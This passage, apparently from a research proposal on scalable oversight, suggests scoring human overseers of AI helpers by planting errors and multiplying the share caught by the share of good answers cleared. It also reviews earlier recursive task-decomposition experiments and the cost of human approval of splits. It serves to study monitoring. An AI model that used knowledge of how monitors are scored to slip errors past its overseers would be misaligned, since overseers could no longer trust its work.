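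The experiment should also measure oversight, since there is little point in imposing human structure that doesn't help people catch mistakes. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* uses a suitable score, which multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the bad cases and clears 80 per cent of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero. Researchers could plant errors in some of the helpers' answers and calculate this score for the human overseers at each scale.

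Earlier experiments cover parts of this comparison. Christiano and colleagues measured the extra computation in 2018, but only on toy tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained recursive models that didn't need human approval for how they split tasks. Engels and colleagues compared overseers of widely varying ability but did not measure the cost of oversight. None of these experiments shows how the penalty changes with scale on a task that people can't judge alone.

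The full comparison would be expensive mainly because people would have to approve the splits. Researchers could save money by having a model imitate them, but they would still need real people at the largest scale, because a model trained on approvals of simpler splits might accept a split that no person could follow.
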